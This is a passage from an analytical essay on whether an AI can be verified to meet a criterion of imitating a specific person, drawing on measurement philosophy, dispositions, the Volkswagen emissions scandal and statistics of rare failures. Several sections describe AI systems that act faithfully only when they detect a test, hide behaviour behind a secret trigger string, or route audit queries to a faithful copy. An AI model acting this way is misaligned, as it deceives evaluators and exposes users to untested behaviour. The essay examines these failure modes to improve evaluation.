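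Scientists have also stopped measuring it in the usual sense. They used to do so with great care. AIST (2019), a Japanese research institute, describes how its researchers measured the shape of a silicon crystal sphere, about 94 millimetres across, to within less than a nanometre. Their result and those of several other institutes provided the basis for an agreed value. At the time, a small metal cylinder in a safe near Paris still defined the kilogram. Analytik News gives 20 May 2019 as the day when new definitions replaced it. BIPM's *SI unit*, a page from the international bureau responsible for the system of units, now defines the kilogram by fixing Planck's constant at exactly

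6.62607015 × 10^-34 joule seconds

No experiment can now find a different value in these units. An experiment like the one with the sphere instead determines how much matter makes a kilogram.

If passing for a human were like this, a committee could decree which AIs pass. Convention plays a smaller part in Roko's criterion. Somebody has to choose the target, the conditions and the tolerance, just as somebody has to choose a unit before weighing a stone. Once those choices are made, whether a given system meets the criterion is a matter of fact, as the stone's mass is.

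### Whether a property is more than its measurement

The physicist Percy Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, is a real counterpart to the readers in Roko's imaginary mechanics book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) connects his philosophy with his laboratory work. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Existing gauges failed at these pressures, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where no gauge worked. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" used to measure it, a view philosophers call operationalism. Taken strictly, it implies that length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing light are different concepts. Bridgman allowed scientists to use one name for both as long as the procedures give the same numbers wherever both can be used.

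"Passes for Ana in a laboratory chat" and "passes for Ana when in charge of a bank vault" describe the results of different procedures. Using one name for both assumes that the results agree, which anyone testing an AI should check.

jimrandomh's remark that a test is something you do before it matters may sound operationalist, but a strict operationalist could not even state his worry. If passing simply means getting certain results in a test, then an impostor that gets those results passes, and it makes no sense to add that the test was mistaken. The philosopher Donald Gillies made the general point that a procedure which defines a concept is automatically a valid measure of it. Yet everyone understands what it means for a bank teller to pass a trustworthiness test without being trustworthy. jimrandomh's objection depends on there being a property beyond the test result, so he needs the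 distinction between criterion and test as much as Roko does.

Realists about measurement hold that there is such a property. Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, describes measurement as estimating the ratio between a magnitude and a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports the realist argument that if a procedure's result were correct by definition, scientists could hardly speak of error or try to reduce it. Realists add that different procedures often agree, presumably because they respond to the same facts.

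Turing tests support this second argument less than physics does. LLaMa with a persona won 65 per cent of its games with one group of judges and 45 per cent with another. A realist can reply that the two groups were measuring different things, since the human players also differed. If so, a win rate doesn't directly measure how close the system is to a person.

Realists can also accept that some choices are conventional. The physicist Ernst Mach pointed out that thermometer fluids expand at different rates as they warm. He held that no fact determines which of them expands evenly until scientists adopt one as the standard. The weights in the average distance between a machine and Ana are conventional in the same way.

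Bridgman accepted early on that physics has good concepts that can't be measured directly, such as the stress inside a solid block. He required only that the theory containing them connect with measurement somewhere. Einstein similarly replied to Bridgman's criticism of general relativity that a theory's assertions need not all be individually testable. By this standard, Roko may use his criterion in a theorem without a way to measure it, but he still needs to connect it to something observable, which his post left for later.

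### Hardness and other quantities that come from a procedure

For some quantities, operationalism is close to the truth. In a Rockwell test, a machine presses a specified point into a piece of steel under a specified load, and the depth of the dent gives the hardness number. Rockwell hardness is defined by this test, so it makes no sense to ask whether a correct test really measures it. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones can scratch the others. It gives only an order, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so the step from 9 to 10 need not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2.

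A win rate in Turing's game, like a Rockwell number, is the result of a procedure. GPT-4.5 with its persona won 73 per cent of its five-minute games against certain people, before certain judges. Equal increases in the win rate also need not mean equal progress, since an exact copy of a human would score 50 per cent and a rise above that is a move away from exact imitation.

Engineers trust Rockwell hardness numbers because long experience connects them with how steel wears in use, but nobody has comparable experience connecting an AI's win rate in five-minute chats with what it would do if it ran a bank.

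### Fragility and what a thing would do

Fragility is a closer comparison than any of these. A glass that never leaves the cupboard is still fragile, because it would break if someone struck it. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. Ana's 60 per cent is also a disposition, since it describes how she would answer her friend, whether or not he ever asks.

Philosophers who wanted to define every term by observation had trouble with dispositions such as solubility. Rudolf Carnap proposed that if something is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out, this rule doesn't determine whether something is soluble if it never goes into water. Under the rule, a sugar lump that stays in the bowl is neither soluble nor insoluble. A definition of passing that covered only tested conditions would have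 the same gap, and it would leave out the conditions that worried jimrandomh.

On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed this analysis. Roko's criterion amounts to a vast collection of such conditionals with probabilities added. For every condition, if the system were in that condition, it would respond with the same probabilities as Ana.

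Fragility allows for exceptions, whereas the criterion as worded in Roko's comments does not. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman count something as disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible ways of being struck. A thick steel bar that would snap only if a hammer hit one exact spot at one exact angle is not fragile. The more lenient criterion in Roko's post comes closer to this ordinary notion of a disposition. But Manley and Wasserman's account has the same difficulty with averages, because somebody has to decide how much each of infinitely many cases counts.

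### The wire that goes live when touched

The philosopher C. B. Martin found a flaw in the simple conditional analysis that matters for testing. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagines a dead wire connected to an "electro-fink", a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it live. The wire would conduct if touched, so the analysis counts it as live, even though it is dead until something is about to touch it. The device can also work in reverse and make a live wire dead at the moment of contact. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that this version is hardly exotic, since a fast circuit breaker does almost the same thing.

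An AI company could build something similar by handling ordinary conversations with a cheap model and sending any that look like tests to an expensive, faithful copy of Ana. The cheap model corresponds to the dead wire. Testers would always get Ana's answers, but the model talking to everyone else would be nothing like her. Developers could produce the same effect without meaning to deceive anyone, if they fixed each fault as soon as a tester found it. The system would then give humanlike answers to the testers' questions only because testers had asked them.

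Lewis repaired the analysis by looking inside the thing. On his version, something is disposed at a given time to give response r to stimulus s if and only if:

1. It has some intrinsic property B at that time, meaning a property of its own, independent of its surroundings.
2. If it underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause it to give r.
3. No other intrinsic property would have to be added to complete the cause.

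The dead wire has no such property, because it gains what lets it conduct only when the device switches on. A live wire attached to the reverse device has such a property but would lose it on contact. Lewis therefore gets both cases right.

Keeping B fixed is a thought experiment for a wire, but engineers can often do it with software. They can save a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), instructions and settings. Testing this copy, which the company can neither swap nor repair, would expose the cheap model.

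Using a saved copy would not expose a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, because the copy keeps whatever causes this. Philosophers disagree about such cases. Lewis thinks one glass can have two opposite dispositions, if one of its properties would make it break when struck and another would remove that property before it broke. Sungho Choi denies that such a glass is fragile, because its own structure would prevent it from breaking.

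Roko doesn't need to settle this dispute, because his criterion counts signs of a test as part of the condition. A model that matches Ana only when such signs are present fails, whichever philosopher is right about the glass. The test need not change the model, and its results may be accurate for conversations that contain signs of a test. It is a mistake to apply those results to conversations without them.

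The condition depends on which signs of a test reach the system, not on whether anyone is watching. A tester can therefore, in principle, observe behaviour without such signs by secretly recording an ordinary conversation. How far evaluators can do this with a capable AI is a practical question.

Philosophers still disagree about how to analyse dispositions. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, accepts that Lewis solved the problem of finks but argues that he left the problem of masks unsolved, and proposes a revision. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, targets the original analysis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he rejects the usual counterexamples but offers new ones. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, judges that no conditional account yet handles every counterexample satisfactorily.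 This disagreement matters little for Roko's criterion, which states directly what the system has to do under each condition and doesn't depend on a general theory of dispositions.

### Masks, mimics and protective brothers

A mask prevents a disposition from showing without removing it. Packing material around a glass stops it from breaking when struck, but most people would still call the glass fragile. A filter that deletes an AI's threats before anyone sees them is also a mask. If testers examine the AI with the filter on and a customer runs it with the filter off, the customer is using an untested system.

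Lewis's example of Willie raises a related question about what belongs to the system. Willie is weak and a pacifist, but his very big brother hurts anyone who bothers him. Lewis says that the disposition to hurt people is the brother's and not Willie's. Suppose a chatbot passes for Ana because her sister rewrites every message before it goes out. The chatbot and the sister together may pass, but the chatbot alone does not, so anyone who claims that "it" passes has to specify whether "it" includes the sister.

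In the opposite case, something mimics a disposition that it lacks. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it, rushes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, as a fragile dish would, but only because the man intervenes. Lewis suggests that the concept of fragility includes breaking by a direct and standard process. He contrasts this with HIV, which destroys the body's defences and leaves other infections to kill the patient. People still call the virus lethal, so the process matters only for some dispositions.

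A machine might give Ana's answers because it works much as she does, or because it calculates what she would say and says it to avoid discovery. Roko's criterion ignores this difference, just as a virus counts as lethal however it kills. The calculating machine passes if it matches Ana's probabilities under every condition, including those where it gains nothing by imitating her. This may not satisfy people who want more than matching behaviour from a copy of Ana, but Roko says openly that what goes on inside doesn't matter.

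The route may still be good evidence of whether a machine meets the criterion. If we learned that a machine was imitating Ana only to avoid discovery, we would expect it to stop once discovery was impossible, and if it stopped, it would fail the criterion. We would be using our knowledge of how the machine works to predict what it would do in conditions nobody has tested.

### Diesel cars that detected the laboratory

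The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows that a test can mislead even when nobody doubts that the quantity is real. The mass of nitrogen oxides that a car emits per mile is a physical quantity that laboratories can measure accurately. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation stating that software in some of Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced their effectiveness on the road, where emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

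The case involved about 482,000 cars in the United States. The limit for these cars was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, or 0.84 kilograms over 12,000 miles. At 40 times the limit, a car would emit about 34 kilograms over the same distance, almost all of it where no inspector was measuring.

The laboratory instruments were not at fault, and testing more cars the same way would have produced the same misleading result with greater confidence. In a 2014 study, researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on the road with portable equipment. According to the notice, Volkswagen admitted to the software only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

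Both sides of the LessWrong dispute could cite this case. The cars exceeded the limit on the road from the day they were sold, whether or not anyone knew it, which supports Roko's view of a criterion. But regulators had approved them based on a test, which is the sort of failure jimrandomh was worried about.

The EPA and European regulators kept the quantity but changed the conditions under which they measured it. A week after the notice, the EPA told carmakers that it might add tests under any driving conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. The European Union had started work on road tests before the scandal, and made them compulsory for new car models from September 2017. The European rules required a trip of 90 to 120 minutes, divided about equally between town, country and motorway driving. They excluded altitudes above 1,300 metres and temperatures above 35°C, and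 at first allowed nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

The European rules therefore set the conditions and the tolerance, neither of which Roko fully specified. They also make the requirement narrower than "clean under all circumstances", because a car could meet the limit on every permitted trip and still emit far more at a higher altitude or on a hotter day.

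## What a finite number of tests can show about all conditions

The criterion in Roko's comments requires a machine to match Ana in all circumstances, but a tester can try only a small fraction of them. One clear difference refutes the claim that a machine meets the criterion. If Ana would never steal from her friend and the machine does so once, the machine fails. But no number of matching answers proves the claim, because the two might differ under the next condition.

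Most differences are less obvious than a theft. A tester needs about a thousand answers under that one condition to reliably tell Ana from the machine that says yes slightly less often than she does.

There are far too many conditions to test them all. A language model processes text as word-pieces, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, different inputs exactly 100 pieces long. If 8 billion people had each run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang, they would have completed fewer than 10^37 tests. Most of the possible inputs are gibberish, but even if only ten pieces could sensibly follow at each point, 10^100 inputs would remain.

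### The rule of three

Testers can't try every condition, but they can draw conditions at random from the kind of use they care about. Suppose that in each use the machine has a probability p of doing something Ana never would. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the rate at which a clean run becomes unlikely, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

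Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3 ÷ n, a run of n tests with no failures would have had less than a 5 per cent chance, so 3 ÷ n is a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 0.0003, so a billion uses could still contain 300,000 deviations. The true number may be zero, since the rule gives an upper bound rather than an estimate. Lowering the bound to one expected deviation in a billion uses would take three billion clean tests.

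This result concerns the average version of the criterion. A machine certain to steal under a condition that occurs once in a billion uses would almost certainly pass 10,000 random tests, but it fails the worst-case version completely.

The rule of three also assumes that testers recognise every deviation they see. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made a more cautious calculation at OpenAI. They predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic above a certain rate after the release of GPT-5.4, then audited about 700,000 samples of that traffic. They assumed that they would be sure to notice a new kind only if it appeared in the audit at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This gave a threshold of one case in 35,000, nearly seven times the rate that the rule of three would give.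 The audit found no new kinds, but one that occurred just below the threshold rate would still appear about 28,000 times in a billion replies.

### When real use differs from the tests

The bound applies to real use only if the machine deviates as often in real use as in the tests. Suppose a machine never deviates when its input contains signs of a test, and steals in 1 per cent of other conversations. After 10,000 clean tests, the rule gives an upper bound of 300,000 thefts in a billion real uses, but the actual number would be about 10 million.

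If 100 of the 10,000 tests showed no signs of being tests, only those 100 would be evidence about ordinary use. They would give a bound of about 3 per cent, and the machine would have a 37 per cent chance of completing all 100 without stealing.

Tests can mislead in this way even when the system has no motive to behave differently. Williams and colleagues forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave by taking real conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user message, and having the new model write the next reply. One behaviour they counted was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulated environment and the real one. Without such differences,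 their largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

### Rice's theorem and its limits

A tester with access to the program has no general method for working out from its code, without sampling, whether it matches Ana. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, rather than how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

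Suppose that some program is an exact copy of Ana, and that an algorithm could decide whether any given program behaves as this copy does. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M to the end, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like the copy. The new program behaves like the copy if M eventually stops, and never answers anyone if M runs forever. We could therefore use the algorithm to find out whether M ever stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the algorithm we supposed cannot exist.

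The theorem covers programs in general, which may use unlimited memory and time. But a fixed neural network that accepts inputs up to a fixed length has only finitely many possible inputs, and it computes its probabilities for each one in a finite number of steps. In principle, a computer could go through every input and find the largest distance between the network and a target with known probabilities, which would settle even the worst-case version. Nobody can do this in practice, because there are 10^470 inputs of just 100 pieces.

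*Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler, 2009) discusses a similar limit in the online world Second Life. Each script could use at most 16 kilobytes of memory, so an algorithm can in principle decide whether a given script will ever stop. But scripts could start other scripts and exchange messages with them, so a chain of scripts could have as much memory as it needed. Likewise, an AI system that saves files and reads them later is less limited than the network inside it.

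A general claim can also be established without trying every input. Mathematicians prove statements about infinitely many numbers without checking each one, and somebody might prove a general claim about a network from its structure. But that proof would require knowledge of how the network works, which asking it more questions does not provide.

### Reciting the right answers

Neumann and colleagues also consider an interrogator who can only ask questions. They want to distinguish people from finite-state machines, which are simple devices with a fixed number of internal states, such as the controller of a lift. They prove that no interrogator who follows fixed rules can establish with certainty, after any finite number of questions, that the answers come from such a machine or that they come from anything more powerful.

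The proof uses a reciting machine like Chutchev's. Suppose an interrogator asks Ana 1,000 questions and concludes that she is not a simple machine. A simple machine that recites her 1,000 answers, and has no answer for a 1,001st question, will lead the interrogator to the same conclusion, which will then be wrong.

The proof in the other direction uses the fact that a powerful computer can exactly simulate a simple machine. Roko can ignore this half of the result, because his criterion doesn't depend on how a system produces its answers. But the reciting machine matters to him, since it passes a long interview even though it is nothing like Ana.

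The result has two limits. An interrogator who picks questions at random would probably expose the reciting machine, because its answers would soon stop fitting the questions, though this gives high confidence, not certainty. The reciting machine also has to be large enough to store the whole interview. Neumann and colleagues point out that the problem becomes decidable if the interrogator knows an upper limit on the number of states. For very small machines, a finite number of tests can therefore settle the worst-case version. If two machines with at most ten states each ever give different answers, some sequence of at most 19 questions will reveal the difference. With only two possible questions at each step, a tester who can restart the machines needs to try just 2^19, or 524,288, sequences.

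Tests can also fail because the tester doesn't know what to ask or how to judge the answer. In Mitropolsky and colleagues' password example, a single question exposes the imitator because the judge also knows the password. An outsider who asked both agents the same question might get two different passwords and not know which was right.

Suppose instead that a machine behaves exactly like Ana unless a message contains a certain string of 12 letters and digits, in which case it does something she never would. There are about 3 × 10^21 such strings, so trying them all at a billion a second would take about 100,000 years. The machine fails the worst-case version, but only someone who knows the string is likely to find out.

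### Whether two services run the same model

Statisticians can give useful answers to the average version, with known error rates. Many companies sell access to Llama, a family of models that Meta publishes for anyone to run. Some compress a model to save money or alter it in other ways, and they don't always tell their customers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat detecting these changes as a two-sample problem. They collect replies from the published model and from the service, then test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

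The same reply hardly ever occurs twice, which makes two sources of replies hard to compare. Llama 3 chooses from 128,256 word-pieces, so a reply of 250 pieces can take about 10^1,277 forms. Gao and colleagues therefore compare replies position by position and count the mismatches. If replies from different sources mismatch clearly more often than replies from the same source, the two sources differ. Shuffling the replies between the two sets many times and repeating the count shows how large a gap could arise by chance.

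In simulations with 25 prompts, about ten replies to each and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, this test's median detection rate for compression, hidden watermarks and similar changes was 77.4 per cent. It always detected a swap for a different model, except between closely related Llama models, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services in summer 2024 and found that 11 did not match the published models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One service's version of a Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

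The test measures an average over whichever prompts the tester chooses. One company's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on extracts from Wikipedia but failed on coding tasks and general instructions. A pass doesn't prove that two sources are equal even on the chosen prompts, because the test misses some changes. The mismatch count can also miss a difference entirely. Suppose one source answers a pair of questions "yes, yes" half the time and "no, no" the other half, while another answers "yes, no" half the time and "no, yes" the other half. They never give the same pair of answers, so the total variation distance between them is 1, but the count shows no difference.

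*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) considers services that swap in a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. If that fraction is 10 per cent, then by the rule of three a tester needs about 30 requests to be 95 per cent sure of getting at least one reply from the cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports detecting a 10 per cent substitution with a few hundred requests, while keeping false alarms within the permitted rate on all 26 honest services. It presumably needs more than 30 requests because a single reply rarely identifies the model that wrote it. If a service swapped the model in only one request in a million, a tester would need about three million requests to be 95 per cent sure of getting even one reply from the substitute.

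*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) allows for services that recognise some audit questions and send them to the advertised model. It combines evidence across questions so it can still detect a difference that appears in only a few of them. This can't help if the service recognises every audit question.

These tests would be hard to use on Ana, who can't give ten independent replies to the same message. They are better suited to checking whether customers are using the same system that evaluators tested. Cryptography offers a stricter check, in which the service proves that the stated model produced each answer. But Gao and colleagues cite one such proof that took 41 minutes for a small network, so the method is not yet practical for large language models.

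### Forecasting behaviour that no test has shown

The rule of three uses only the fact that no test found a failure. Testing a language model can provide more information, because the software can compute how likely the model was to give a particular bad reply even when it gave a harmless one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these probabilities to predict failures before anyone has seen them.

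They call the probability that a query will produce a given behaviour its elicitation probability, and they find that the highest elicitation probability grows in a regular way with the number of queries. They fit a straight line between log n and −log(−log p) using the ten highest values in a test set, where p is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and one in 1,000 reaches 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from -6 to -4, and the method predicts the same proportional change each time the number of queries grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 would then reach about 0.2 per cent, and one in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries would probably have seen no bad replies, but would know to expect some as the number of queries grows.

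In one experiment, Jones and colleagues generated queries designed to get Claude models to explain how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

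The "worst-query risk" that Jones and colleagues forecast is the highest elicitation probability in a random sample of queries, not the highest under any condition that exists. The method therefore concerns the average version, though it covers rarer cases than the rule of three does. It assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues leave the effect of a difference between the two to later work. They checked their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase.

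Several groups have since studied rare behaviours. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people use these models so much that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent after release. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9 as too small to estimate by ordinary sampling. Newer methods try to sample more where failures are most likely. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal signals to find partial replies that seem likely to end in failure, then sample more continuations of them.

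*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures using only prompts and replies. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, and generates variations that do at least as badly. It then repeats the selection and variation. Suppose each round keeps the worst tenth and, after four rounds, a fifth of the remaining prompts produce the failure. The probability that a random prompt produces it is then about 0.1^4 × 0.2, or 1 in 50,000. With ordinary sampling, a tester would need about 150,000 prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

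Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write extremely long replies and, for some models, how often they get stuck repeating themselves. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of distribution. They warn against reading the estimates as forecasts of how often such failures will occur in real use.

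Testers who care about the worst case can search for it directly by adjusting prompts until the system misbehaves. Jones and colleagues note that such a search may find failures too rare to come up in practice, and may miss others because it tries the wrong kind of input. The machine fails the version of the criterion in Roko's comments if the search finds something Ana would never do. If the search finds nothing, testers can't use the rule of three to bound the failure rate in real use, because the conditions weren't drawn at random.

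## What size, training and origin can show that tests cannot

Extra testing doesn't help if an impostor passes as often as a faithful copy. jimrandomh extended his story about the bank to make this point. The bank now advertises for tellers in two places, a community college and a private forum for con artists who are brilliant actors. The con artists will pose as college applicants until it is too late, so the bank's test of trustworthiness is almost irrelevant. He thought the bank would do better to avoid attracting them.

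### Recruiting from the college or the forum

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an applicant who has passed is dishonest:

P(dishonest | pass) = P(pass | dishonest) × P(dishonest) ÷ P(pass)

Here P(pass) is the share of all applicants who pass. If half the applicants are dishonest, and honest and dishonest people both pass 95 per cent of the time, the probability that someone who passes is dishonest is 0.95 × 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or 50 per cent, the same as before the test. If dishonest people pass only half the time, 72.5 per cent of all applicants pass, and the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.725, or about 34 per cent.

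The result also depends on where the applicants come from:

| Dishonest share before the test | After a pass, if the dishonest pass 95% of the time | After a pass, if the dishonest pass 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (college) | 1% | 0.5% |
| 50% (mixed) | 50% | 34% |
| 90% (forum) | 90% | 83% |

An applicant from the forum who passes the better test is still far more likely to be dishonest than a college applicant who has taken no test.

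Repeating the better test would help if each result were independent. After five passes, the dishonest share of the mixed pool would fall to about 4 per cent. But if half the con artists always pass and the other half always fail, the first test removes the half who fail, and the dishonest share stays at 34 per cent however often the bank tests the rest.

jimrandomh applied the comparison to developers who use training methods powerful enough to produce a superintelligence, then try to cut the result down to an imitation of one person. A Turing test can't tell them whether they have limited the system or it is hiding its strength. They are recruiting from the forum, and they need evidence about how the system came to be or what it could contain.

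### A table of answers too large to exist

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes an extreme case of a system that passes for the wrong reasons. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's remarks are sensible, perhaps what a particular person would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new sentence from the interrogator, it repeats the search using everything said so far. Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", although it can answer anything sensibly for an hour.

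Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. Roko doesn't have to take a side in this dispute. A table of all Ana's possible answers, stored in the right proportions, would meet his criterion for conversations of up to an hour. A smaller table with answers only to the questions testers are likely to ask could mislead a tester.

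Such a table becomes implausible once the questions are varied enough. Block estimates, partly from an arbitrary assumption, that an hour's test allows 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. Shieber (2007) grants this in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, but argues that even a short test can rule out any table that could physically exist.

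He starts by supposing that a judge draws conversations at random from all possible ones. A system that can handle fewer than half of them has less than about a 1 in 500 chance of handling three-quarters of a sample of 100, and less than about a 1 in 10^27 chance with a sample of 1,000. A good score is therefore strong evidence that the system can handle at least half of all possible conversations, including those nobody has tried.

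English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character about doubles the number of possible inputs, and a table that covers half of them must also double in size. Shieber estimates that the universe could store at most 10^200 bits, a figure he rounds up generously. That is about 2^670, so the table could cover inputs of only around 670 characters, less than a minute of speech. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would rise only to about 4,000 characters.

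For an actual machine, the limit is much lower. A language model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), each stored in 16 bits, holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. By the same reasoning, a table of that size would run out of room after about 44 characters. Given this limit, a model that does well in longer conversations on randomly chosen subjects must be working out many of its answers rather than looking them up.

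The judge must choose the questions at random. Shieber warns about the "cooked demo", in which a judge asks only what the machine's makers have prepared it for. An outsider can't know how the judge picked the questions, so the transcript looks just as impressive. A company's published conversations with its own system are therefore much weaker evidence than answers to a sceptic's questions.

However, the argument excludes only memorised answers. A con artist doesn't rely on those, and neither does a machine that works out what Ana would say and says it, except when a message contains a secret string of 12 letters and digits. Storing that string takes about 72 bits. Any realistic limit on the size of a language model that left room for an imitation of Ana would also leave room for 72 more bits.

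### Whether the smallest model is the faithful one

Roko's reply to the worry about deception also relies on size, but it requires the smallest model that imitates a person, not just a small one. In the comments under *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, he argued that this model would have no exotic behaviours and that machine learning works because it picks the smallest model that fits the data.

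His argument does deal with the secret string. Suppose one program is a copy of Ana, and another is the same copy plus a rule for the secret string that takes 200 bits to write. Both fit everything she has said. A learner that halves a program's weight for every additional bit will prefer the plain copy by a factor of 2^200, about 10^60. No amount of ordinary testing would separate the two so decisively, because no tester would guess the string.

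But ordinary training doesn't look for the smallest program. Developers usually choose the number of parameters in advance, and training adjusts their values to reduce errors. This may favour simple patterns, but it isn't guaranteed to, and no algorithm can find the shortest program for every set of data. A program's length also depends on the programming language, as it did in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

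A learner that found the smallest model might still not find a faithful one. When answers vary, statisticians often define the smallest model as the one that minimises the sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to record the data with its help. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record. Suppose Ana's record includes ten refusals to do something dishonest, and a model without a rule for them gives each a probability of one in a million. Recording each refusal takes about 20 bits, or 200 for all ten. If the rule would take 300 bits to write, leaving it out gives a lower total, so the learner removes one of Ana's scruples as if it were an exotic behaviour.

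With 16 refusals, the rule would save 320 bits, so the learner would keep it. This is why Roko asks for "enough data", but at 10,000 decisions a year, Ana would meet a one-in-a-million condition only about once a century.

Conditions that never arise in the data cause a different problem. Perhaps Ana will lend her friend up to £500 and has lent him money every time he has asked, but he has never asked for more than £200. The rules "Ana lends him money" and "Ana lends him money up to £500" both fit the record perfectly, so a preference for short rules leads to the first, which is wrong. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. Giving them hundreds of a person's earlier answers barely improved their accuracy on mostly new subjects.

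Roko also proposed a way to build the imitator. Once weakly superhuman AI exists, he would use it to write a controlled set of training data, train another model on that data, refine that model with a much larger set of human feedback, and limit its number of parameters. He suspected this would be by far the easiest part of his scheme. Yet it is close to what jimrandomh warned against, because it starts with a system more capable than a person and relies on later steps to bring it down to human level.

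### Acting only when the leading models agree

Cohen and colleagues' imitator can cope with an impostor among its leading models without trying to pick the right one. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose a faithful model and an impostor have both predicted Ana perfectly until today, when the impostor predicts that she will steal and the faithful model predicts that she won't. The lowest probability is then zero for both stealing and not stealing, so the machine leaves the choice to Ana. She doesn't steal, and the impostor loses all its weight.

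A model counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. A smaller α makes the machine more cautious, because more models can block an action. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the machine starts by giving the true model of Ana a weight of w, the chance that this model ever drops out of the leading group is at most α ÷ w. If α is a thousandth of w, the chance is at most 0.1 per cent.

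As long as the true model is in the group, the machine acting on its own is never more likely than Ana to take a given action, so it never does anything to which the true model gives zero probability. Actions that Ana sometimes takes can become slightly more common, because the machine may hand the decision to her. In the earlier case, the two leading models gave her a 60 and a 50 per cent chance of saying yes. If the 60 per cent model is the true one, the machine's answers and hers together come to 56 per cent yes and 44 per cent no, so noes are a tenth more common than with Ana alone.

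The excess can build up over many decisions, so the machine has to ask less and less often. Write θ for the probability that it asks at a given step, and A for the number of possible actions. The expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is at most

A α^-3 (24 ÷ w + 12)

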